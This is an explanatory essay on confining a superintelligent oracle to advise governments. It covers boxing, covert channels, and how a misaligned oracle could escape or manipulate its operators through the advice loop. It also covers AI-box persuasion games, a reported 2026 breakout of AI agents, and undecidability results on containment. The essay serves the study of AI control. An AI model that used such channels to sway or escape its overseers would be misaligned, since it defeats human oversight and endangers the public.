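# Using an isolated superintelligence for political and social decisions

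## The proposal and the case for it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. One suggestion for living with a superintelligence is to make it a very restricted oracle. It would have no connection to any network, see the world only through a camera pointed at a screen, and reply only on a second screen. People would consult it only on political and social questions.

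The proposal is informal, with no founding paper or recognised author, but it combines older ideas. Speculation about a machine that governs goes back at least to 1948, and isolation was for years the standard reply to worries about advanced AI. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that sceptics fifteen years earlier assumed developers would keep such an AI locked up behind suspicious, well-trained gatekeepers.

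Definitions of superintelligence differ. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as a system that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares the system with large organisations of people instead of with individuals. The comparison with organisations matters more for a government adviser, because a finance ministry is already a large organisation, and a machine that beat its best economist might add little. A machine that could reason better than the whole ministry would be worth consulting, but the ministry would struggle to check its work.

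### The set-up

The computers stand in a closed room with no network cable or wireless equipment. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists further precautions, including a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves), a concrete bunker and explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. He trusts simple physical barriers more than sophisticated ones, because a superintelligence might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock by blinking a light at it but could not break down a wall without limbs.

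Inside the room, a camera faces a screen. The operators choose what appears on that screen and read the output screen. They can show the machine budget tables, court rulings or the morning's news. A rule limits their questions to politics and society, which includes pensions and electoral law but excludes chemistry and software design. The box is the whole arrangement meant to keep the machine from affecting the world except through its approved channel, and boxing is the practice of building one. Release means giving the machine any way to act beyond its output screen, such as an internet connection or the authority to make payments.

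Suppose a government is considering raising its value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent. The operators show the question on the input screen, followed by several thousand pages covering past tax receipts, household spending surveys, opinion polls, and the coalition agreement. The camera captures the pages as images, and the machine extracts the text. Some hours later, the output screen shows an estimate of the extra revenue, a warning that poorer households would lose a larger share of their income, a forecast that one coalition party would rebel, and a recommendation to pair a smaller rise with a rebate.

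An operator copies this by hand into a memo. Treasury economists check the figures they can, and the finance minister takes the memo to cabinet, where ministers argue and vote. If they approve the tax rise, parliament still has to pass a law and tax offices still have to collect the money. The machine only displays output on a screen, and people do everything else, including choosing which pages to give it.

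### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The vocabulary for such machines comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarises his "castes" of AI. Besides the oracle, these include the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which autonomously pursues objectives that may be very long-range. An oracle would tell the cabinet what a two-point rise is likely to do. A genie told to raise another ten billion a year would rewrite the tax code, send out the tax demands and stop. A sovereign would run the public finances indefinitely, pursuing its own goals.

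The castes differ less than their names suggest. Grace reports Bostrom's view that each could more or less imitate the others. If officials faithfully carry out an oracle's written plan, the result is the same as if a genie had carried it out, except that somebody has time to refuse between the answer and the action. Bostrom also thought it odd to build a genie and then contain it heavily, since the owners might as well ask for blueprints and carry them out themselves.

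Yudkowsky argued, in an old reply quoted by Grace, that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals. Grace adds that he may since have changed his mind. In his example, when somebody asks the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel as if you wanted anything, yet you had to want to answer and know to look at your watch. A superintelligent answer requires far more of this unnoticed goal-seeking, because the system must decide what to find out and pick one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering, and the sealed machine with two screens is a precaution against the agent.

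### What the box is for

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers or users intend. Greater ability makes this worse. Armstrong starts from the premise that intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, so a superintelligence would be much better than humans at getting what it aims for, even when the aim is a mistake. The aim need not be hostile. Suppose training left the tax adviser with the single goal of forecasting revenue as accurately as possible. It could improve its forecasts by getting more computing power, answering easier questions, or controlling the economy it forecasts, while a shutdown would end its forecasting altogether. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an oracle would have a reason to escape, to gain computing resources and perhaps influence what people ask it.

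Bensinger and colleagues think that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building one that did would be lethally dangerous. This worry is now based on reported incidents as well as thought experiments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July.

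Builders can respond either by shaping an AI's goals (motivation control) or by limiting what it can do, regardless of its goals (capability control). Grace's *Superintelligence 13* (2014) sets out Bostrom's main capability controls, which are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

John Danaher, summarizing Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2014, describes two forms of boxing. Physical containment takes away robot arms, radio and anything else the machine could use to break out. Informational containment restricts what information goes in and out, and in its most extreme form the AI can answer only "yes" or "no" on a text terminal. The political adviser is fully contained physically, but its output is fairly unrestricted, and a page of prose on value-added tax gives it much more room to influence people than a single word would.

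Incentive methods arrange the machine's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Danaher singles out Bostrom's scheme of cryptographic reward tokens, strings of numbers that mean nothing to people but that the AI values above everything. The first token gives it 99 percent of the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on. The next token is therefore worth ninety-nine times all the later ones together, so a long-term plot that endangers it is a poor choice for the AI. One of Bostrom's doubts about the scheme bears directly on government. The AI might fear "regime change" among the people who hand out the tokens, and take precautions. The scheme also requires builders who can make an AI want tokens, which is partly why Danaher finds it hard to separate from motivation control.

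Stunting means handicapping the system with slow hardware, little memory or a restricted supply of data. The handicap must be severe enough that the machine can't overcome it, but not so severe that it leaves only an ordinary, dull program. Bostrom was wary even of confining an AI to a topic as narrow as peptide chemistry, because a superintelligence might infer a great deal from facts that look harmless. A political adviser's data can hardly be restricted in this way, because it needs the news, which covers almost every subject.

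Tripwires are tests and alarms that shut the project down. They can check for attempts to breach the box, sudden jumps in ability, or suspicious changes in the system's internal processing. The camera-and-screen proposal includes no tripwires, but a cautious government could add them.

### Why a plan without good goals appeals

The proposal is attractive mainly because it relies on capability control and doesn't require solving the problem of giving an AI good goals, which specialists regard as open. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment work at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (interview with Patel, 2026,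 *Paul Christiano*). Confinement looks dependable by comparison. Armstrong thought that we probably already know how to do capability control, and that there was more to gain from research on motivation.

Armstrong also argues that groups with opposing values could agree on what a safe oracle is. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, the machines would differ, because each would have to contain most of its makers' values. But the same groups would all describe a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong compares the two using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values take a very long description, so by this rough measure a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. The argument is strongest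 for questions of fact, since rival parties could agree on what counts as an accurate revenue forecast and still disagree on whether the tax should rise.

Russell wrote that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers rather than a general-purpose agent. Grace is more guarded about capability control in general. She compares it to slowing research, since someone less careful may soon build an unconstrained machine that overtakes the boxed one. But she allows that a controlled AI could help people reach a more stable position before that happens.

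### Five premises

A defender of the proposal needs all of the following.

1. An AI can do great harm only by acting on the world.
2. A machine with a camera and a screen has one possible act, which is to display something.
3. The people who read the display stay free to ignore it.
4. Keeping to political and social questions gives much of the benefit of a superintelligence and little of the danger.
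5. The people in charge will keep up the isolation and the restriction.

If they all hold, a government can consult a superintelligence without knowing whether its goals are good.

Premises 1 and 2 follow Danaher's simple model of an AI, which has sensors that take in information, a processor that works on it, and actuators through which it acts. An AI whose only actuator is a screen cannot carry out even the most brilliant plan. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject boxing as a strategy, accept that an AI would be safe if its computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody were allowed near them. They add that it would also be useless, and that a useful box must have an opening. Some writers doubt that any opening can be kept narrow enough, because they think information must leak.

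Premise 3 is based on the ordinary experience that cabinets receive expert advice every week and reject much of it. Ministers would not have to obey a machine either, and its operators could switch it off. Grace quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought the book gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. However, the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes games in which a person playing the boxed AI has often talked a human guard into letting it out.

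*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that even an oracle can count as an agent that acts indirectly, because its answers inform the decisions of users who do act. A defender of the proposal can accept that description, because the oracle still acts only through people who can reject its advice. How much protection this gives will depend on whether people can still realistically reject the advice after the oracle has been right fifty times in a row.

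Premise 4 sets this proposal apart from other oracles, and the best argument for it starts from an objection to boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its owners hope to obtain miraculous technology. Alice must then do many things she doesn't understand, and she becomes the AI's arms and legs. Armstrong similarly fears brilliant inventions with undetectable "poison pills" inside. Ministers, however, know what a tax rise is and how to enact it, and a later government can repeal it. Political advice also seems to escape the charge of uselessness, since its benefits come through decisions that governments have to make anyway. This reply is limited because a minister can fully understand a measure without understanding its consequences.

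Even a truthful machine can also give harmful answers about a harmless subject. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI that gives public advice to two opponents, a defender and an attacker. In one of their examples, each player searches one of two places for a treasure. Without advice, each player's expected share is half. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's expected share rises to three quarters, but if both hear the advice, it falls back to half. Similarly, a tax authority that published its oracle's advice on which firms to audit would also inform the evaders. Secrecy would restore the advantage, but the government would then be acting on advice its citizens can't see.

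Premise 5 is a prediction about people. Asked whether developers can just keep the AI in a box, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "They won't." AI companies now work hard to connect their systems to the internet, because a system that can browse the web and read a customer's email earns more. A defender can reply that a state adviser has no customers and that governments already run sealed facilities for their secrets. This reply addresses the profit motive, but it does less to address pressure from a finance minister who has come to rely on the machine and wants its figures by morning, with live market data instead of photographed pages.

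## What one-way channels can and cannot stop

According to the second premise, a machine with a camera and a screen can only display things. Whether that is true depends first on the hardware. The camera must carry information only in, and the screen must carry it only out. A link that physically carries information in only one direction is called a one-way channel. Engineers have studied such links since at least the 1980s, mainly to guard secrets.

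### The data diode

The standard device for one-way communication is the data diode. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a network device that lets data travel in only one direction. It typically joins two networks with different levels of secrecy. For instance, a defence ministry may want its secret network to receive weather reports without letting anything secret flow back.

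*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999) explains how Australia's defence research organisation built a one-way data link from off-the-shelf parts. Two fibre-optic devices normally exchange data over a pair of glass fibres, one for each direction, with a light source at one end of each fibre and a light sensor at the other. If the builder leaves out one fibre, data can flow only one way. Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes a similar link that Curt Nilsen, a manager at the American laboratory, devised while working on arms-control monitoring. It sends data with a light-emitting diode and receives it with a photodetector. A camera facing a screen works in much the same way, because the screen gives off light and the camera only senses it.

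People can check a data diode by looking at it to confirm that there is no return fibre and that nobody has swapped the receiving sensor for a part that can also transmit. If both checks succeed, Stevens argues, nothing else in the system has to be trustworthy, and even malicious software on both networks could not send data backwards. He doubted that firewalls would ever earn the same trust, because the software they use to filter traffic has too many bugs. That doubt looks better founded now that two AI models have reportedly broken into the UK AI Security Institute's best-defended simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

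With hardware like this on both sides, the sealed adviser can't hack another computer directly. An intruder usually sends something to a target and studies what comes back. The adviser receives images from the input side but can't send anything there, and its output goes only to a pane of glass. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, makes the related point in its security manual that one-way links force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it hard for an attacker to use one path both to break in and to carry information out.

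The adviser can't copy itself to another computer, because the copy would have to leave as text that somebody typed up. It can't operate motors, valves or payment systems, because the screen doesn't control them. But real hardware leaks some information through unintended physical routes, which is why Armstrong's precautions include a metal cage and a bunker.

However, a diode only protects the sending side from the receiving side, not the other way around. Stevens warns that a virus or an infected document can pass through in the permitted direction and damage the receiving network. He suggests adding virus checkers, though he considers them less dependable than the physical lack of a return cable.

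The camera link only carries data in, so the machine cannot use it to affect the outside world. The output link carries the machine's answers out, and the hardware does not protect the people who receive them. Copying answers by hand helps a little, because an official who writes a forecast into a memo passes on the words but no hidden code. If the ministry later had a computer read the output screen to save time, malicious code could get out. Harmful advice can get out whether a person or a computer reads the screen. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warns organisations that move data between systems with different levels of trust not to expect a single appliance between two networks to eliminate the risk, and tells them to examine their whole flow of data instead.

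### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a version of this problem in which a customer runs a program written by somebody else. For example, a company might process its accounts with a bought-in program and worry that it will secretly pass them to the program's owner. Lampson calls a program confined if it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller, which here is the company.

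Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. First, a program can leave data in storage that its owner reads later. Second, it can misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, by encoding information in the amount charged. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this leak to a few bits, or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. Third, the program can use a covert channel, one that nobody meant to carry information, such as its effect on how busy the computer is. With a suitable code, the program can send data through any effect that an outsider can observe, though perhaps very slowly. A designer therefore has to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubted that there would be a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

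The words "except its caller" in Lampson's definition matter for a political oracle because they let a confined program send its caller anything. That is fine for a company worried about theft, since it already owns the accounts. But the oracle's callers are its operators, whom the box is supposed to protect, so a machine could fully meet the definition and still give the cabinet a disastrous plan.

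Lampson noticed this second danger, that a program may fail to do its job properly, but set it aside. He saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, though he took some comfort that the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. A cabinet often wouldn't have that evidence. If the machine forecasts that a tax rise will bring down the coalition and ministers drop the idea, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

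One of his rules also applies, by analogy, to the officials who carry out the machine's advice. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too, or the data can escape through it. An oracle is likewise only as well confined as the officials who follow its advice, and no one proposes confining them.

### The loop through the operators

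A one-way channel in and a one-way channel out form a loop once people read the output and choose the next input. Stevens describes a small loop of this sort. The computer at the receiving end of his diode can't confirm that a message arrived, so some data may go missing. His software numbers the messages and lists the gaps, and someone has to take the list back to the sending side, which resends the missing ones. He insists that the list must not travel electronically, because an electronic return path could become a covert channel. The person carrying the list is also a return path, though only for the list.

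The operators of a political oracle carry much more than that. In the tax example, the loop might run as follows.

1. The output screen shows a revenue forecast and remarks that household spending figures by region would make it more accurate.
2. An operator finds this sensible and asks the statistics office for the figures.
3. The figures appear on the input screen. The machine now has the data, and also evidence that these operators follow its suggestions.
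4. The next answer makes use of both.
5. The cabinet adopts the machine's smaller tax rise and rebate, and parliament passes them.
6. Some months later, the tax receipts and the newspapers appear on the input screen and show the machine what its advice did.

An inspector would find both links working as designed, even though the machine has influenced what it is shown and changed a country's tax law. This doesn't require bad intentions, since a good human adviser would also have asked for the regional figures. But a misaligned machine could use the same loop to learn which arguments a particular minister finds hard to resist, and its success would depend on how easily its readers are persuaded.

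One remedy is for the operators to show the machine a question and the relevant papers, let it answer once, and then restore it to its earlier state. This matches one of Lampson's requirements, that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. The machine never learns whether anybody took its suggestion, whereas in an exchange of two hundred questions it could try out a remark, watch the reaction and adjust.

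The reset clears the machine's memory, but the operators still remember its past forecasts, and if the last one proved right, they will trust the next one more. The documents they give the machine can also carry information past the reset. Next month's newspapers will report the tax rise that the machine recommended, and a folder of its old memos would work as an external memory. Operators could hold all of this back, but a political adviser needs recent news, and some of that news will be about the effects of its own advice. A forecast of next year's revenue, for example, is worthless if it ignores this year's tax rise.

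### Counting the bits

Another way to restrict the machine is to limit how much it can display. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages the machine can choose between, so twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any one of 2^20 (1,048,576) messages.

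Prose carries less information than its length suggests because much of it is predictable. Claude Shannon had people guess English text letter by letter and estimated that each character carries about one bit. A page of 3,000 characters therefore holds about 3,000 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 10^903 different pages. Random characters could hold several times more, but operators would notice a page of gibberish.

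| Channel | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 bits |
| One page of prose | 3,000 bits |
| Two hundred pages of prose | 600,000 bits |
| One uncompressed colour image, 1920 by 1080 pixels | 50 million bits |

The figure for the image is about two million pixels multiplied by 24 bits of colour each. A picture of a printed page contains far less usable information, because most of its pixels show blank paper. Even so, five thousand pages of budget papers would give the machine around 15 million bits, thousands of times as many as it would send back in a one-page answer.

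Limiting output makes some kinds of escape much harder. Suppose the machine consists of a trillion numbers, each stored in eight bits. To copy itself out as ordinary prose, it would have to display about 2.7 billion pages, and somebody would have to type them into another computer. Instructions for building a similar machine would be much shorter, which is one reason to rule out questions about software design.

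The number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. A cabinet that asks whether to go to war can get its answer in one bit, while a page of pension statistics may take 3,000 bits and do no harm. One bit is enough for the war question because the generals have already drawn up the plans and the troops are waiting, so the machine only has to choose. Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers keeps it from flattering a minister or slipping in a plan of its own, but it doesn't make the decision any less important.

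The same arithmetic applies to what the machine learns about its readers. If it sees whether the operators accept or reject each of twenty suggestions, it receives up to 20 bits about them, which is enough in principle to tell a million types of reader apart. In practice it would learn less, because people's reactions partly predict one another, but it would need far fewer distinctions to work out which minister worries most about the next election.

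### Chalmers's leakproof system

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether builders could make an AI completely leakproof. He imagined them developing it inside a simulated world whose laws gave it no way to affect anything outside, watching how it behaved, and giving it access to the real world only if it seemed benign.

Chalmers concluded that perfect isolation is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them. To use it, people must at least observe it, and observing it lets some information out. The builders can also choose to release it, so an AI that can talk to them can give them reasons to, such as the diseases it would cure and the poverty it would end. Chalmers was thinking of a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice, and he expected it to understand human psychology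 well enough to know exactly what to say.

Chalmers argued that an AI that had read human texts might not need a conversation to escape, because it could model its observers and behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out. Builders would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They could not talk to the AI or tell it anything about people, and they would have to remove any oddities in the simulated world that hinted at a designer. He thought a superintelligence might still find clues they had missed, and that one that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, where he thought they could allow at least some time for observation.

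The claim that observation lets information out is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that enough gets out to do damage. The argument that damage would follow depends mostly on the prediction that a superintelligence could talk its keepers into releasing it. Chalmers's main evidence for this was the games in which a person plays the boxed AI. They show that a player can persuade some guards, but not how a trained team of operators would do against a machine.

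A political oracle, though, wouldn't need to be as persuasive, because its readers already run a country and it can influence them without getting out. Persuading a finance minister to adjust a tax is easier than persuading a guard to unlock the door. The proposal also breaks both of Chalmers's rules from the start, since its operators talk to the machine and give it thousands of pages about human beings.

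In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers praised the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for tracing the leakproof idea back to Lampson. Yampolskiy thought that an AI should stay confined after the tests, even if people had reason to believe it benign. Chalmers disagreed because he expected somebody to build an unconfined AI eventually and preferred the first one to be benign. The camera-and-screen proposal keeps the AI confined, as Yampolskiy recommended, so the loop has to stay safe indefinitely rather than for a trial period.

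### How much a machine could learn by watching

Keeping information out of the box matters only if a superintelligence can learn a lot from a little. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that it can. In the story, the average human has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second. The pattern lasts just under seven weeks and contains 4,194,304 bits. A second pattern arrives ten years later. The patterns are frames of a video from a universe with different physics, and with a decade to study each frame, human scientists work out much of that physics. Humanity is the intelligence in the box, in a simulation run by less intelligent aliens. A single image on the adviser's input screen would contain nearly twelve times as many raw bits as one of those frames.

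Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data limits what anyone can learn. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and repeated information adds nothing. But he thinks this limit is so far above human performance that it offers no reassurance.

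The story is less clear-cut about escape. Its humans spend a long time planning theirs but can do nothing until the aliens teach them how to signal back. They then escape in three alien days. In the first half hour, they study the aliens' psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. The humans learn what they need by watching, but they can use that knowledge only once they have an output channel and readers who trust them.

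A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes the claim about the apple in detail. The first few frames of a video rule out a great many possible worlds, but the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The frames also contain misleading evidence, because two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other. To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, this counts against the idea that masses attract. The apples' pull on each other is a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. The physicist Henry Cavendish had to build special apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the wind to measure such a force. Titotal also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity, so nobody could have deduced one from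 them.

More generally, intelligence can't replace suitable observations and experiments. The objection refutes the literal claim about three frames, but it is weaker evidence that a sealed machine would stay ignorant. titotal also concedes that no real advanced AI would have so little data.

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher who commented on Chalmers's paper, made the broader objection that a brain in a vat cannot break out. He argued that intelligence depends on a body and constant interaction with the surrounding world, so a program confined to a computer could not become superintelligent. Chalmers replied that if bodies and surroundings matter, builders can give the AI a robot body or simulate an environment for it. This answers Heylighen's doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but gives up some of the isolation. The dispute may hardly matter for the political adviser,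 because its makers could train it in contact with the world and isolate it afterwards.

Neither objection gives much reason to feel safe once the adviser is at work. Titotal asks for observations that suit the question, and a government's papers are full of them. Opinion polls, coalition agreements and newspapers are mostly people's own accounts of what they want and fear, which reveal far more about voters and ministers than a falling apple does about gravity. The operators also provide the experiments. When a government follows the machine's advice to change a tax, it tests the machine's model of the economy and of the cabinet, and the results come back through the camera.

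## Whether safety can be proved in advance

Before switching the machine on, a government might want proof that the machine will never harm people. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that the mathematics of computing rules out such a proof. The Max Planck Society publicised the result in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem is correct, but it is narrower than that headline suggests.

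### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It is often hard to tell which kind a program is, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to find a single method that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop on that input.

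Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it could not be perfect. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no single method answers every case correctly. Many individual cases can still be easy, as the countdown from ten shows.

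### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect test for halting.

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if that run ever ends, does something harmful.
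3. Running T harms nobody, because it is a computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18. The program is short and easy to read, but certifying that it will never open the safe requires proving the conjecture, which was still unresolved in November 2026.

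So far the proof rules out a checker that works for all programs, but a superintelligence is only one program. To apply the proof to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and has at least one definite way of harming people. They argue that this follows from the unlimited complexity of both the machine and the world it has to deal with. Predicting the machine would then require predicting every program it might run.

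Their definition of containment is also stricter than the everyday one. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything needs no predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A computer buried in concrete would not count as contained under this definition, because the concrete blocks harmless actions too. The third step of the proof also assumes that isolation works, since it treats a computation with no outside connection as harmless.

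### Rice's theorem

The same paper also uses Rice's theorem, a more general result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a property of this kind.

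Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, not to how it does so. For example, anybody can check whether a program has more than a hundred lines by counting them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this distinction to question whether containment is always undecidable. Two programs might give identical answers even though one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it, and then erases it. Only the other program is properly contained. Containment therefore depends partly on a program's inner workings, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

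Fox agrees with Alfonseca and colleagues in the case where only the machine's output counts as potentially harmful. He suspects that containment is undecidable anyway, partly because a machine might persuade somebody to reprogram it. For the political adviser, the design of the room, which engineers can inspect, is a separate question from the effects of the adviser's answers.

### The reply from Cambridge

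Within weeks, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers routinely prove properties of particular programs, including an operating system, even though no procedure can check every program. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling AI, acknowledges the same limit in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs".

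CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. Designers could likewise build a machine that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that a machine can be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

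Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification) works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers. But they think a superintelligence would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with "the hardest problems facing society", which they say include epidemics, poverty and climate change.

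This counterargument is stronger on complexity than on undecidability. A general programming language can express programs that always stop, and a machine can accept an enormous range of inputs, such as a budget, without running each one as a program. However, the problems that make a political adviser worth having require broad inputs and complicated reasoning, which make it much harder to prove anything about the adviser's answers.

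The paper illustrates the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which can support either side. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify one. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 programs with only five internal states each were still unresolved. By 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge had settled the five-state case, using methods that handled many programs at once and individual proofs for the hardest ones. Proofs about these particular programs were possible even though no general method exists, but the programs were vastly simpler than an AI.

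### Machines designed for proof

Later work has studied how much a designer gains by giving up generality. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI only from parts that provably stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network provably stops because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the network's input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every answer.

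Checking every possible input to the political adviser is possible only in theory. If a camera image contains 50 million bits, the number of possible images has about 15 million digits. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Every answer the system gives is then certain to pass the judge's check, but somebody still has to write a judge that recognises bad answers, which Melo and colleagues identify as the main difficulty in practice.

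They also warn that a model guaranteed to stop can lose that guarantee when it is put inside a loop, because the loop may never end. A counter that forces the loop to stop restores the guarantee, and a timer on the power supply would do the same for the sealed adviser. But no such timer limits the loop between the adviser and its operators, since a cabinet can keep coming back with new questions for years.

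Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that stopping is not enough. One fixed, finite machine can be checked in principle, though this may take an impossibly long time. No method can certify safety across all possible finite machines, and under fairly general conditions no method can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

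CSER's distinction applies here too, because a proof about a particular modification may be possible even if a general method is not. The operators can also avoid much of the problem by forbidding the machine to modify itself and restoring it to the same state after every answer. But they would need a new proof whenever they replaced it with a better model.

### Rare failures and deliberate ones

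Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might help, but a checker using them would at best have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". People already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and have good practical reasons to trust them. The researchers think it is far from obvious that the same trust would be justified for a superintelligence.

Pérez-Acle's simulations show why it might not be possible to prove safety in advance. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe, and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. He then wrote programs that ran a checker on themselves and did the opposite of what it predicted, as in Turing's argument.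 Seven checkers that took shortcuts were wrong every time about the program written to defeat them, and only the one that ran the program for the full time allowed was always right.

The random programs were tiny and had no purpose, so we can infer little about real AI systems from their failure rate. But if the adviser were a misaligned superintelligence that understood its checker, it would have the motive and ability to behave like the adversary. A low error rate on ordinary programs would then be little reassurance that the adviser was safe.

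Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can be useful without judging every program. It can keep a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, though it will turn away some safe programs. Part of the Linux operating system already does this, admitting only extensions it can prove safe.

### What a proof could cover in the sealed room

The adviser's screen is easy to specify. Engineers could require it to show only letters, digits and punctuation, in black on white, with at most 3,000 characters per question. A small program between the machine and the screen could discard everything else, and engineers could prove that program correct without knowing anything about the machine's goals. They could prove the timer and the reset correct in the same way.

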